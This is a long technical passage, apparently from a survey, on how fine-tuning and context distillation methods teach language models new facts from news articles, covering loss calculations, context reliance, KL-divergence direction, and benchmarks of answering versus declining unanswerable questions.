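A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the training answer about Velmouth contains the word "crack". With the article, the model can find the word by reading and might already give it a probability of 0.98. Without the article, it might give the word 0.05. The model computes a score for each word, and the softmax step turns these scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the score for "crack" with a strength equal to one minus the word's probability.

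| Article in the training example | Probability of "crack" | Loss | Push on the word's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The push is nearly 50 times weaker when the article is visible. Even that small push doesn't have to store anything about Velmouth, because the model can also lower the loss by getting slightly better at reading. The probabilities are made up, but any model that reads well will show this kind of gap.

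This explains only part of the result, because Park and colleagues also counted the loss on the news item itself. The item was new to the model, so its words should have produced a high loss at first and pushed the model to store them. But training on the item's words is plain fine-tuning, which had worked badly on its own. Putting the item first seems to cancel the benefit of the question-answer pairs, so the model learns roughly what plain fine-tuning would have taught it. If a developer puts the article in the user's prompt and masks it from the loss, as is common, the model also misses what it would have learned from plain fine-tuning.

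### Facts tied to the text before them

The calculation assumes that the model never stores the facts. It might instead store them but be able to recall them only when the same text comes first. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in models trained on plain passages, with no questions in the training data.

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages containing several facts, then asked about each fact in order of appearance. The later a fact came in the passage, the worse the models recalled it. Scores for word overlap with the correct answer fell by up to 56%. The researchers then placed the preceding part of the passage before the question, making sure it did not contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer almost fully recovered, so the models had stored the facts but needed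 the earlier text to recall them.

Their explanation is that training links a new fact to everything the model is attending to when it predicts the fact. They prove this for a simple case in which one relevant word and one incidental word receive almost all of the attention. After one training step, the model predicts the new fact if both words are present, but if the incidental word is missing, it predicts what it previously associated with the relevant word. In their example, a passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and later reports his 2022 World Cup win. A model trained on it may fail to recall the win when a question doesn't mention the birth date.

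Obvious remedies did not work well. Training on single sentences helped a little with later facts but harmed recall of the earliest ones, perhaps because it was no longer clear whom words such as "he" referred to. Paraphrasing the passages lowered recall at every position. This conflicts with Yamamoto and Kawahara's finding that 200 paraphrases per article helped a great deal. The number and quality of the paraphrases may explain the difference.

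Zhou and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big).$$

At each position $t$ in a passage of $T$ tokens, the penalty compares the model's prediction from all the text so far with its prediction from only the last $k$ tokens. Lowering the penalty trains the model to predict the World Cup win without the distant birth date. Training with this penalty and a term that protects unrelated knowledge cut the dependence on earlier text by 45.2%.

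Their test could also show which problem causes contextual shadowing. A researcher could take a model trained with the Velmouth article before the question, give it only the sentence about repairs lasting until September, and ask why the bridge closed. If the model recalls the crack, it had stored the fact and tied it to the article. If it still fails, it probably never stored the fact.

### The same article after the question

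Associative distillation also includes the article in every training example about the news, yet it improved closed-book answers in Yu and Ji's experiment. The results look contradictory until we separate the loss on the article from the loss on the answer. With $T$ for the article, $i$ for the question and $r$ for the answer, the loss in associative distillation is $-\log P(T \mid i) - \log P(r \mid i, T)$. Putting the article first changes it to

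$$L_{\text{article first}} = -\log P(T \mid g) - \log P(r \mid g, T, i),$$

where $g$ is the general request for news that comes before the item in Park and colleagues' conversations.

The answer term is nearly the same as in associative distillation. In both methods, the model can read the answer from the article above it, so the answer tokens teach it little about the news. The article term differs because, with the article first, training makes the article more likely after a request such as "Tell me more about the Velmouth bridge", but doesn't train the model to recall the article when a user asks why the bridge closed.

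Writing out the article also helps with the dependence that Zhou and colleagues found. If the model can recall the crack only after the opening words of the report, it can supply those words itself by writing them first.

This is an inference from the losses and separate experiments. No published study appears to have trained the same model in both orders. The existing studies also differ in ways that could matter. Yu and Ji used full news articles, open questions and a 2023 model, while Park and colleagues used very short items and multiple-choice questions that require reasoning.

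The inference fits how the model wrote its own training answers in the New News experiment. It was instructed to reason before giving the final answer, and to act as if it already knew the news. Many of those answers probably restate the relevant part of the news item between the question and the conclusion. If so, the most successful format in that study had much the same order as associative distillation.

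A direct test would train models on the same articles, questions and answers, count the loss on the same tokens, and change only whether the article comes before or after the question. The researcher would then test each model twice, once answering directly and once after being told to write out the relevant article. If the article-first model does well only in the second test, it has stored the news but hasn't learned to retrieve it before answering.

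### Training a model to pick the right passage

In open-book use, where the model has the article when a user asks, the low loss on a visible answer is no longer a problem. But if the model already reads the answer correctly 98% of the time, it has little left to learn. Training is more useful when reading is harder, for example when a search system returns several passages and only one is relevant.

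Putting an unrelated passage before a question can make a model drop the answer it learned in training. This happened in over 60% of cases in an experiment on six models by Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). *Better and Worse with Scale*, by Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, studied two families of models with between 14 million and 13 billion weights and found that the larger models were better at ignoring false claims in the prompt but worse at ignoring irrelevant words.

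RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), a method Berkeley researchers published in 2024, trains models for this situation. Each training question comes with several documents, most of them distractors that don't contain the answer. The target answer quotes the relevant document and shows the reasoning from it. Suppose a model given one report on Velmouth and four on other bridges assigns "crack" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.98. The loss is then about 0.5, and training can lower it by teaching the model to find the right report.

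Some of RAFT's training examples leave out the relevant document and include only the distractors, to make the model memorise some answers. The loss on these examples is high again, as in naïve distillation, so they can teach the model facts. By Gao's argument, they also reward guessing until the model has learned those facts, and here the model would be learning to guess with irrelevant articles in its context. A developer using RAFT for news therefore sets the balance between reading and memorising by choosing the share of these examples.

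### Reliance on the passage rises, then falls

Training a model on examples that include passages doesn't guarantee that it will keep using the passages it is given. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tracked three models of about seven billion weights while they learned to follow instructions, testing them at intervals with passages that contradicted what they had learned before. One passage gave a fictional history in which the capital of France is Lyon, and a model counted as relying on the passage if it answered "Lyon".

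Llama 2 7B relied on the passage 30% of the time before training on TULU, a general instruction dataset. Reliance rose to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%, while the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving. On a set of passages about invented world events, reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so the decline was not the usual overfitting from repetition. Instructing the model to prioritize the passage did not prevent it.

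Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by removing parts of the training data. The table shows how reliance changed after its initial rise.

| Training data | Later drop in reliance |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, a general instruction set | Yes |
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or capitals, tested on capitals | Yes |
| Only Alpaca examples that include a passage or other input | Yes |
| SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word | Yes |
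| Alpaca without the quarter of examples that were easiest to answer with no passage | Barely |
| SQuAD without the same quarter | No |

The drop comes from examples whose answers the model can produce without the passage. A question about which country Messi plays for may come with a summary of his career, but the model can answer it from prior knowledge. Early in training, examples that need the passage have the highest loss, so they dominate the gradient and the model learns to use passages. Once it can do that, their loss is low, and most of the remaining gradient comes from examples that don't need the passage. In the Messi example, his name predicts the answer better than the passage does, so training shifts the model's attention back from the passage to the name.

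Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen in a one-layer model, in which training changes only where the model attends. Attention measured in Llama also rose and fell, but they draw no causal conclusion from that measurement. The filtering results are stronger evidence because removing the redundant examples largely eliminated the drop.

This should be less of a problem with news, since a model can't normally answer a question about a new event without the article. But some questions about a news story don't depend on the news. "Which country is Louisville in?" could easily appear among questions about the shooting there, and the model can answer it without reading the article. A developer can find such questions by measuring the loss on each answer with the article left out. If the loss on "crack" is 3.0 without the article and 0.02 with it, the example teaches the model to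 use the article, which it wouldn't do if the loss were 0.02 either way.

Training can also make a useful example redundant. In the theoretical model, a training step that can change the stored facts makes the name predict the answer better, so the passage becomes less necessary. This seems to conflict with contextual shadowing, where training with the item in view stored almost nothing, but the models may have started in different states. A model that has not yet learned to use passages has a high loss even when the answer is visible, and may lower it by memorising. Park and colleagues started from models that had already been trained to follow instructions and could use the item from the start.

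Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a news item could also make it worse at using that item when it appeared in the prompt, an effect they call overexposure. A developer who wants one model to answer questions both with and without the article should repeat the open-book test after closed-book training.

### The cost of making a model trust its passages

One way to prevent the drop is to add training examples whose passages contradict what the model knows, so that answering from memory gives a wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues enlarged Alpaca by 10% with such examples. The model then followed altered biographies more often, because the biographies resembled the added examples, but it did no better when instructed to end a famous quotation differently. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%. For news, a loss of that size on accurate articles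 would probably outweigh the benefit.

Training only on tasks that come with passages can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), this training made Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, more faithful to its passages but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. The score also fell when answers had a similar length before and after training, so shorter answers do not fully explain the drop.

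A milder approach is to mark the training examples whose answers depend on the supplied passage. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that after instruction training, models were worse at using supplied text when the prompt was in the chat format. In three common training sets, few examples depended on text from the user, so a model could learn to give the user's words less weight. They added a special marker to the prompts of the examples that did. When a later prompt included the marker, the model gave more attention to the supplied text. A news service that always supplies an article could add the marker to every request.

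*Task Matters* (2025) reports that pushing a model to rely more on the passage can do harm when the model's own knowledge should prevail. It also warns that when language models are used as graders, their prior knowledge can bias their scores. This is a particular risk with news, where a grader that learned the name of a former chief executive may mark down an answer that correctly names the new one.

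### Full articles and one-line corrections

The form of the passage appears to matter a great deal. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models from three families before and after instruction training. When the only evidence for a false fact was a short statement substituting it for the true one, the instruction-trained models followed it much less often than the original models did. The paper describes this as sensible behaviour, since the statement was false and had nothing to support it. When a coherent passage supported the false fact, the gap almost disappeared, and both groups followed it between 88% and 100% of the time.

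*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found similarly high rates in four of the five models it tested. When the prompt included a single passage, these models followed it 94% to 100% of the time, and their certainty about their own answers made little difference.

These figures make the fall to 35% less alarming for current systems, but they don't contradict it. Goyal and colleagues followed older models through training and included short trick instructions in their tests, whereas the 2026 studies tested finished models. The passages about invented world events were also coherent, yet reliance on them still declined from its peak. Wangsajaya (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, reports that each stage of instruction training changes how a model uses its context, and recommends training on a balanced mixture of examples.

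For a news system, supplying the full article is probably safer than supplying only the headline. A bare statement that the Velmouth bridge has closed looks much like the unsupported substitutions that instruction-trained models rejected, while a report that mentions the crack, the inspectors and the repair date looks more like the passages they followed. But these experiments used false facts, so they don't show directly how often a model would reject a true but very short news item.

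### When the articles don't contain the answer

A model that nearly always follows its passage can still give a wrong answer if the passage doesn't answer the question. In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented news, so that a model could not rely on having read the real story. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, 1,800 news articles about them, and the questions. Each question has seven options, one of which is that the articles do not give the answer.

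In one timeline, an article reports that the blogger Selvia Renek published an investigation that spread under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. Another reports that Renek questioned whether a certification programme was robust enough to fix systemic problems. The test question asks what the author of the investigation questioned about the programme, so the model has to combine the articles. Glockner and colleagues then made the question unanswerable in different ways:

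- They removed every article that contained one of the necessary facts.
- They changed the question so that it contradicted the articles, for example by asking what Renek questioned about the programme's cost.
- They asked for a detail that the articles don't give, such as Renek's doubts about whether the programme could address exploitative labour.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices. For unanswerable questions, the only correct choice is to decline. Random choice would give 14.3%.

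| Model | Answerable | Article missing | Contradicts the articles | Asks for too much detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 medium, 14B | 79.7 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 76.3 | 44.9 | 42.8 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 79.4 | 41.7 | 38.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, small sample | 88 | 25.3 | 15 | 15 |

GPT-4 Turbo was the best at answering but declined unanswerable questions far less often than either Qwen model. The larger Qwen model answered slightly more questions correctly than the smaller one but declined fewer of the unanswerable ones. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The results still show that a high score on answerable questions can hide a strong tendency to guess.

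The kind of missing fact also mattered. If the articles no longer link Renek to the hashtag, they don't show who wrote the investigation, but they still include what Renek said about the programme. When models failed to decline in such cases, they gave the original answer in 70–91% of their errors, as if nothing were missing. That answer is true in the fictional world, so it isn't a hallucinated detail, but it is still a guess because nothing in the prompt connects Renek to the investigation.

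Irrelevant articles made the models less accurate. Glockner and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant articles from 0 to 80, and most of the drop in accuracy came with the first 20. Qwen2.5 14B usually declined to answer when a fact was missing and there were no irrelevant articles, but with 80 it often answered as if the link between Renek and the investigation were still there.

The test has some weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of the questions that combine articles when it had no articles and only four options, more than twice the rate expected from chance. Since a related model wrote the stories, the correct options may have sounded more likely. In a check of 350 examples, the majority answer from three human annotators matched the intended answer 94% of the time, so a few labels are probably wrong.

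Glockner and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and they advise against training on their dataset because a model could learn the habits of its question writer. But a developer could adapt their method to build training examples from real news. For the Velmouth story, the model would see the article and learn to answer "a crack" when asked about the closure and "I don't know" when asked who designed the bridge. With the article in the prompt, as with facts in a loaded knowledge LoRA, the model can tell from the beginning which question it can answer. The harder examples should include near misses, such as an article that names the designer of a different bridge in Velmouth.

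A model trained this way might learn to decline when a supplied article lacks the answer, but it wouldn't necessarily decline without an article. It would then have to judge whether its weights contain the designer's name, and reading articles gives it little practice at that.

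## Matching a teacher's word probabilities instead of its answers

The student trains without the article in both naïve distillation and context distillation, but in context distillation it learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Learning from the probabilities doesn't necessarily make the student invent less, and most experiments with this method are on tasks other than news.

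### What the probabilities add

For a question $i$, an answer $r$ and a news article $T$, the loss compares the original model $A$, which reads the article, with the student $A'$, which doesn't:

$$L_{\text{cd}} = \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid T, i, r_{<j}, A)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid i, r_{<j}, A')\big).$$

Here $r_{<j}$ is the part of the answer before token $j$, and the dot stands for every possible next token. The loss is zero if the student without the article gives every token the same probability as the teacher with the article.

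Askell and colleagues used context distillation in 2021 to build a fixed prompt into a model's weights, and Snell, Klein and Zhong extended it in 2022 to a teacher's reasoning. In 2023, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues used it to teach models about new subjects in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*.

The 2023 method starts with a one-sentence definition, for example of ChatGPT, and has a model write five continuations of it. The teacher gets the definition and a continuation, while the student gets only the continuation. Where the definition doesn't affect the prediction of the next token, the teacher and student already assign the same probabilities, so the loss is zero. The changes to the student's weights therefore come mainly from words that the definition helps to predict.

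GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, was tested on sentences whose endings follow from the definitions. For instance, if a definition describes *Dracula* as a horror series, the model should complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared". Matching the teacher's word probabilities raised accuracy from 34.1% to 65.9% and lowered accuracy on other subjects by 1.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the definitions reached 57.7% and lowered accuracy on other subjects by 15.9 points.

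The advantage over naïve distillation is smaller than it may seem. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's. If the training answers are samples from the teacher, the average loss in naïve distillation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}[-\log q(r)] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ measures the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student can't change. With enough samples, both methods therefore push the student towards the same probabilities. Context distillation gets there with less data, because each example includes all of the teacher's probabilities. But if Lin and colleagues had given their biography students the teacher's probabilities as well as its words, this equation suggests that the students would still have learned to guess.

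With limited training, the teacher's probabilities do help. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a network that reads a document and produces a LoRA containing its content. Halfway through training, they compared two versions on questions about Wikipedia passages. The version trained on the teacher's probabilities scored 0.819 and the version trained only on the teacher's words scored 0.763, where 1 is the base model's score with the passage in its prompt.

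### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

If $p$ is the teacher, the left-hand version is forward KL and the right-hand version is reverse KL. As *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) explains, forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to an answer the teacher supports. Reverse KL heavily penalises it for putting probability on an answer the teacher almost rules out.

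To see how this could affect guessing, suppose ten articles each report on a different injured officer, and each officer went to a different hospital. The student hasn't learned which officer went where, so it can't tell the ten questions apart and has to use the same probabilities for all of them. For each question, the teacher gives 90% to the right hospital and 2% to "not sure", and divides the remaining 8% equally among the other nine hospitals.

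| Answer | Teacher | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right hospital | 90% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| Each other hospital | 0.9% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| "Not sure" | 2% | 2% | 12.4% |

Under forward KL, the best student uses the arithmetic mean of the teacher's ten distributions. "Not sure" has 2% in all of them, so it stays at 2%. Under reverse KL, the best student uses the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten probabilities for each answer), rescaled so that the results add up to 100%. Each hospital has a very low probability in nine of the ten cases, so its geometric mean is only 1.4%. The geometric mean for "Not sure" is 2%, which rescaling raises to 12.4%.

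The two students differ modestly if software samples their answers. The forward student names a hospital 98% of the time and the reverse student 88%, and nine out of ten of those hospitals are wrong. If software always takes the most likely answer instead, the forward student names a hospital every time, while the reverse student always answers "not sure".

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the forward result more generally. When the teacher has text that the student can't see, the best student under forward KL matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the texts the teacher might have had. Gao's formula for imitating a better-informed demonstrator gives the same average.

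Reverse KL can only amplify doubt if the teacher gives "not sure" some probability. A teacher that has just read the hospital's name might give it 0.1% instead of 2%, and a student trained with reverse KL would then give it only about 0.6%. The teacher also has to be confident about the rest, since *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that reverse KL behaves like forward KL when the teacher's probabilities are nearly equal. Once the student has learned where each officer went, it can distinguish the questions, and both directions lead it to the teacher's 90%. The choice of direction therefore matters most for news the student hasn't learned.

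### Training on the student's own answers

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies reverse KL to answers the student writes itself. The student first answers a question without the extra text. The teacher then reads the extra text, the question and the student's answer, and gives its probabilities for each next token. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence at every token of that answer. Training is called "on-policy" when the student writes the training text and "off-policy" when the text comes from the teacher or another source.

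If the student writes that Velmouth closed its bridge because a ship struck it, a teacher that has the article gives "ship" a very low probability, so the loss at that word is high. The student also trains on the kind of text it will produce in use, including its own mistakes, which should reduce exposure bias in the usual sense.

Ye and colleagues argue that forward KL makes a student spread its probability too widely when it can't match the teacher, and that this often leads to "hallucinations". The hospital illustration makes this plausible, but they didn't count invented statements. Their experiments also don't involve news; they cover mathematics, text games and system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model.

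On mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% before training, 78.5% after off-policy context distillation with forward KL, and 79.7% with the new method. On medical questions with an optimised system prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored 71.0% with the older method and 76.3% with the new one. The two methods differ in both the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training text, so these results can't show which difference helped.

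The student also did better with a fixed teacher. In a puzzle game about pushing a box to a target, it won 53.9% of games when the teacher's weights stayed fixed, but only 18.8% when they changed along with the student's.

The extra text in the mathematics experiment was general advice, such as that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. A student might work this out for itself, but it can't work out from a question about Velmouth that inspectors found a crack. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, makes the same distinction. It considers a teacher's extra information safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees in use, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorise it. A news article is harmful by this test. The method may still be suitable, since memorising the article is the aim, but the student is likely to guess at details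 it can't reconstruct.

Reverse KL may also teach new facts slowly. Suppose the teacher gives "crack" a probability of 90%, while the student gives it 0.1% and divides the rest among other causes, to which the teacher gives equally low probabilities. Forward KL pushes up the student's score for "crack" with a strength of about 0.9. Under reverse KL the strength is only about 0.009, because it is multiplied by the student's low probability for "crack". Ye and colleagues also save computation by comparing only the student's 256 most likely tokens. If "crack" isn't among them, the loss has no term for it.

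*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports results that fit this calculation. On two sets of questions about documents, on-policy context distillation was consistently weaker than off-policy distillation. In a controlled test, the documents paired keys with random codes, so no student could infer the right code. On-policy training was least efficient where the document supplied the most information that the student could not infer. As a remedy, the paper proposes using the gap between teacher and student at each token to adjust both the source of the training text and the loss.

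A developer may therefore have to choose between learning the news quickly and discouraging guesses. One compromise would be to train with forward KL on the teacher's text until the student has learned the articles, then switch to reverse KL on the student's own answers. A researcher could test whether this reduces invention by counting unsupported details before and after the switch.

### DiSC and 5,000 news-style passages

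The closest test of context distillation on news comes from DiSC (distillation via split contexts), which Padmanabhan and colleagues introduced in 2026. DiSC takes its continuations from the passage itself, so unlike the 2023 method, it doesn't need a model to write them. It doesn't need generated questions or answers either.

DiSC divides a passage at a sentence boundary. The teacher reads the prefix, which is everything before the boundary, and predicts the suffix, which is the next sentence. The student predicts the same sentence without the prefix. Training lowers the forward KL divergence between them:

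$$L_{\text{DiSC}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(s_k \mid s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}, A)\,\|\,P(s_k \mid A')\big).$$

Here $s_k$ is the suffix, and the formula stands for the divergence over all its tokens. The method averages this loss over five boundaries per passage.

Suppose the Velmouth story had a third sentence: "Velmouth will replace the bearing before the bridge reopens." After "Velmouth will replace the", the teacher gives "bearing" a high probability because its context mentions the crack. The student doesn't at first, and training it to match the teacher teaches it to connect Velmouth with a bearing. It learns little about the repair date in the second sentence, because nothing in the first sentence makes "September" predictable and the teacher's probabilities for the date are about as spread out as the student's.

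DiSC should therefore be best at learning facts that an article later repeats or refers to, and it may miss a detail that appears only once. This follows from the loss, but the published test is unlikely to show whether it happens. The 5,000 passages come from Li and Goyal's Knowledge Update Playground, and the test questions are about the central change in each group of articles, which the articles probably mention more than once.

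The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning here means training on the passages, not on question-answer pairs. The gentler version uses a lower learning rate, so each step changes the weights less.

| Training | News questions | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% |
| Gentler fine-tuning | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
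| Context distillation, 2023 method | 32.1% | 79.4% | 49.2% |
| DiSC | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered instruction-following scores by nearly 15 points and mathematics scores by over 25. Padmanabhan and colleagues say DiSC's losses were under 5 points, but their results show drops of 3.0 points in instruction following and 5.5 in mathematics.

The comparison with gentler fine-tuning is fairer because the researchers chose both versions to limit the damage to older skills. DiSC damaged those skills about as much as gentler fine-tuning did but scored 8 points higher on the news. Across the four models tested, this advantage ranged from 4 to 11 points. The 2023 method protected Qwen's older skills best but taught it less news than gentler fine-tuning did, so imitating a teacher's probabilities isn't enough for good results.

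Fine-tuning mainly damaged skills the models had gained in their final stages of training, such as following instructions, mathematics and coding. In three of the four models, skills that had improved more in those stages declined more after fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that training on plain text moves a model back towards its state before those stages. DiSC may avoid some of this because its teacher has already gone through those stages.

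They also tried adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, to keep the student close to its old probabilities, but the mathematics score still fell to 27.6%. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation uses a similar penalty to protect old facts and worked much better. However, they gave the penalty ten times the weight and included known facts in the training data.

These tests measure skills, so they provide little evidence about factual forgetting. The news test is multiple-choice, so it can't show whether a student invents details. A student could pick "a crack in the main bearing" from a list and then, in an open answer, invent the name of the inspector who found it. Li and Goyal found many such inventions on questions from the same collection, even where the model chose correctly. The test also has no option to decline. Since DiSC uses forward KL, the hospital illustration suggests that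 a student trained with it would guess about details it hadn't learned, but Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Faster writing and better reading

Context distillation usually requires a separate round of training for each document. Charakorn and colleagues' Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a network once, on about 3.2 million texts, and the network can then turn a new document into a LoRA in a single pass. On 100 Wikipedia passages, it scored 0.866, where 1 is the score with the passage in the prompt, and took about a tenth of a second per passage. Ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions scored 0.650 and took more than ten minutes per passage. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to overtake their method with hundreds or thousands of questions.

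The generated LoRA can worsen the model's answers to questions about anything else. When Charakorn and colleagues made one from an unrelated book chapter, the model scored 0.126 on the Wikipedia questions, compared with 0.175 when it had the chapter in its prompt. A LoRA made from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." lowered the score from 0.201 to 0.096. Ordinary context distillation did not cause these drops. The researchers suspect that the network learned to treat every question as being about the loaded document, because it was trained only on such questions. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might prevent this, but they haven't tested it.

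*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also gives each document its own LoRA. It trains both the teacher, which writes the answers used to train the LoRA, and the student, which uses the LoRA. The teacher gets a reward when its answers help the student answer other questions about the document. Unlike the other methods in this section, RoDeL trains each document's LoRA only on the words of the teacher's answers. With Qwen3.5-4B, the better of RoDeL's two versions raised the average word-overlap score against the correct answers from 23.4 to 44.2 on the kinds of document used in training, and from 30.1 to 47.2 on other kinds.

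Some of this gain may not come from remembering documents. The model had to finish reasoning and answer within 1,024 tokens, and each failure scored −2. The student's average reward at the start of training was −0.86, which means that at least 43% of its attempts failed in this way. It could have improved a great deal just by learning to finish within the limit.

The reward may also encourage guessing, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, because "I don't know" normally scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Yan and colleagues tested RoDeL only on questions that the documents answer, so we can't tell from their scores whether this happened.

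### When the student sees the text again

A student trained without an article may still be given it later, for example by a search system, and this may make its answers less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained students by on-policy distillation, then gave them the text that only their teachers had during training. This lowered accuracy in eight of the 14 combinations of models and tasks they tested.

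In the clearest case from medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.0% before training, or 73.2% with an optimised system prompt. After distillation, it scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Adding the prompt turned 15.7% of the distilled model's correct answers into wrong ones. Wang and colleagues explain that the training loss covers only the student's behaviour without the prompt, so training doesn't prevent its behaviour with the prompt from getting worse.

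The texts in these experiments were system prompts, game advice and general guidance for mathematics, and each result comes from a single training run. The results may differ for an article that contains the answer. Charakorn and colleagues found that letting the model reread a long document after Doc-to-LoRA had stored it slightly improved its answers on two sets of questions. But Park and colleagues found a similar problem with news, overexposure, in which fine-tuning on a news item made a model worse at using that item in its prompt.

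Wang and colleagues' remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a forward KL penalty when the student's answers with the text differ from its answers without it. In the Llama example, accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, and accuracy without it hardly changed. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the penalty made the text less likely to overturn a correct answer.

The penalty worked less well where the text was still useful. In one game, a student won 86.5% of the time with the advice and 73.4% without it. Adding the penalty lowered its success with the advice to 70.1%. The same problem could occur with news, because a student often learns only part of an article. If it has wrongly learned that a ship struck the Velmouth bridge, the penalty trains it to keep naming the ship as the cause even when the article in its prompt reports a crack.
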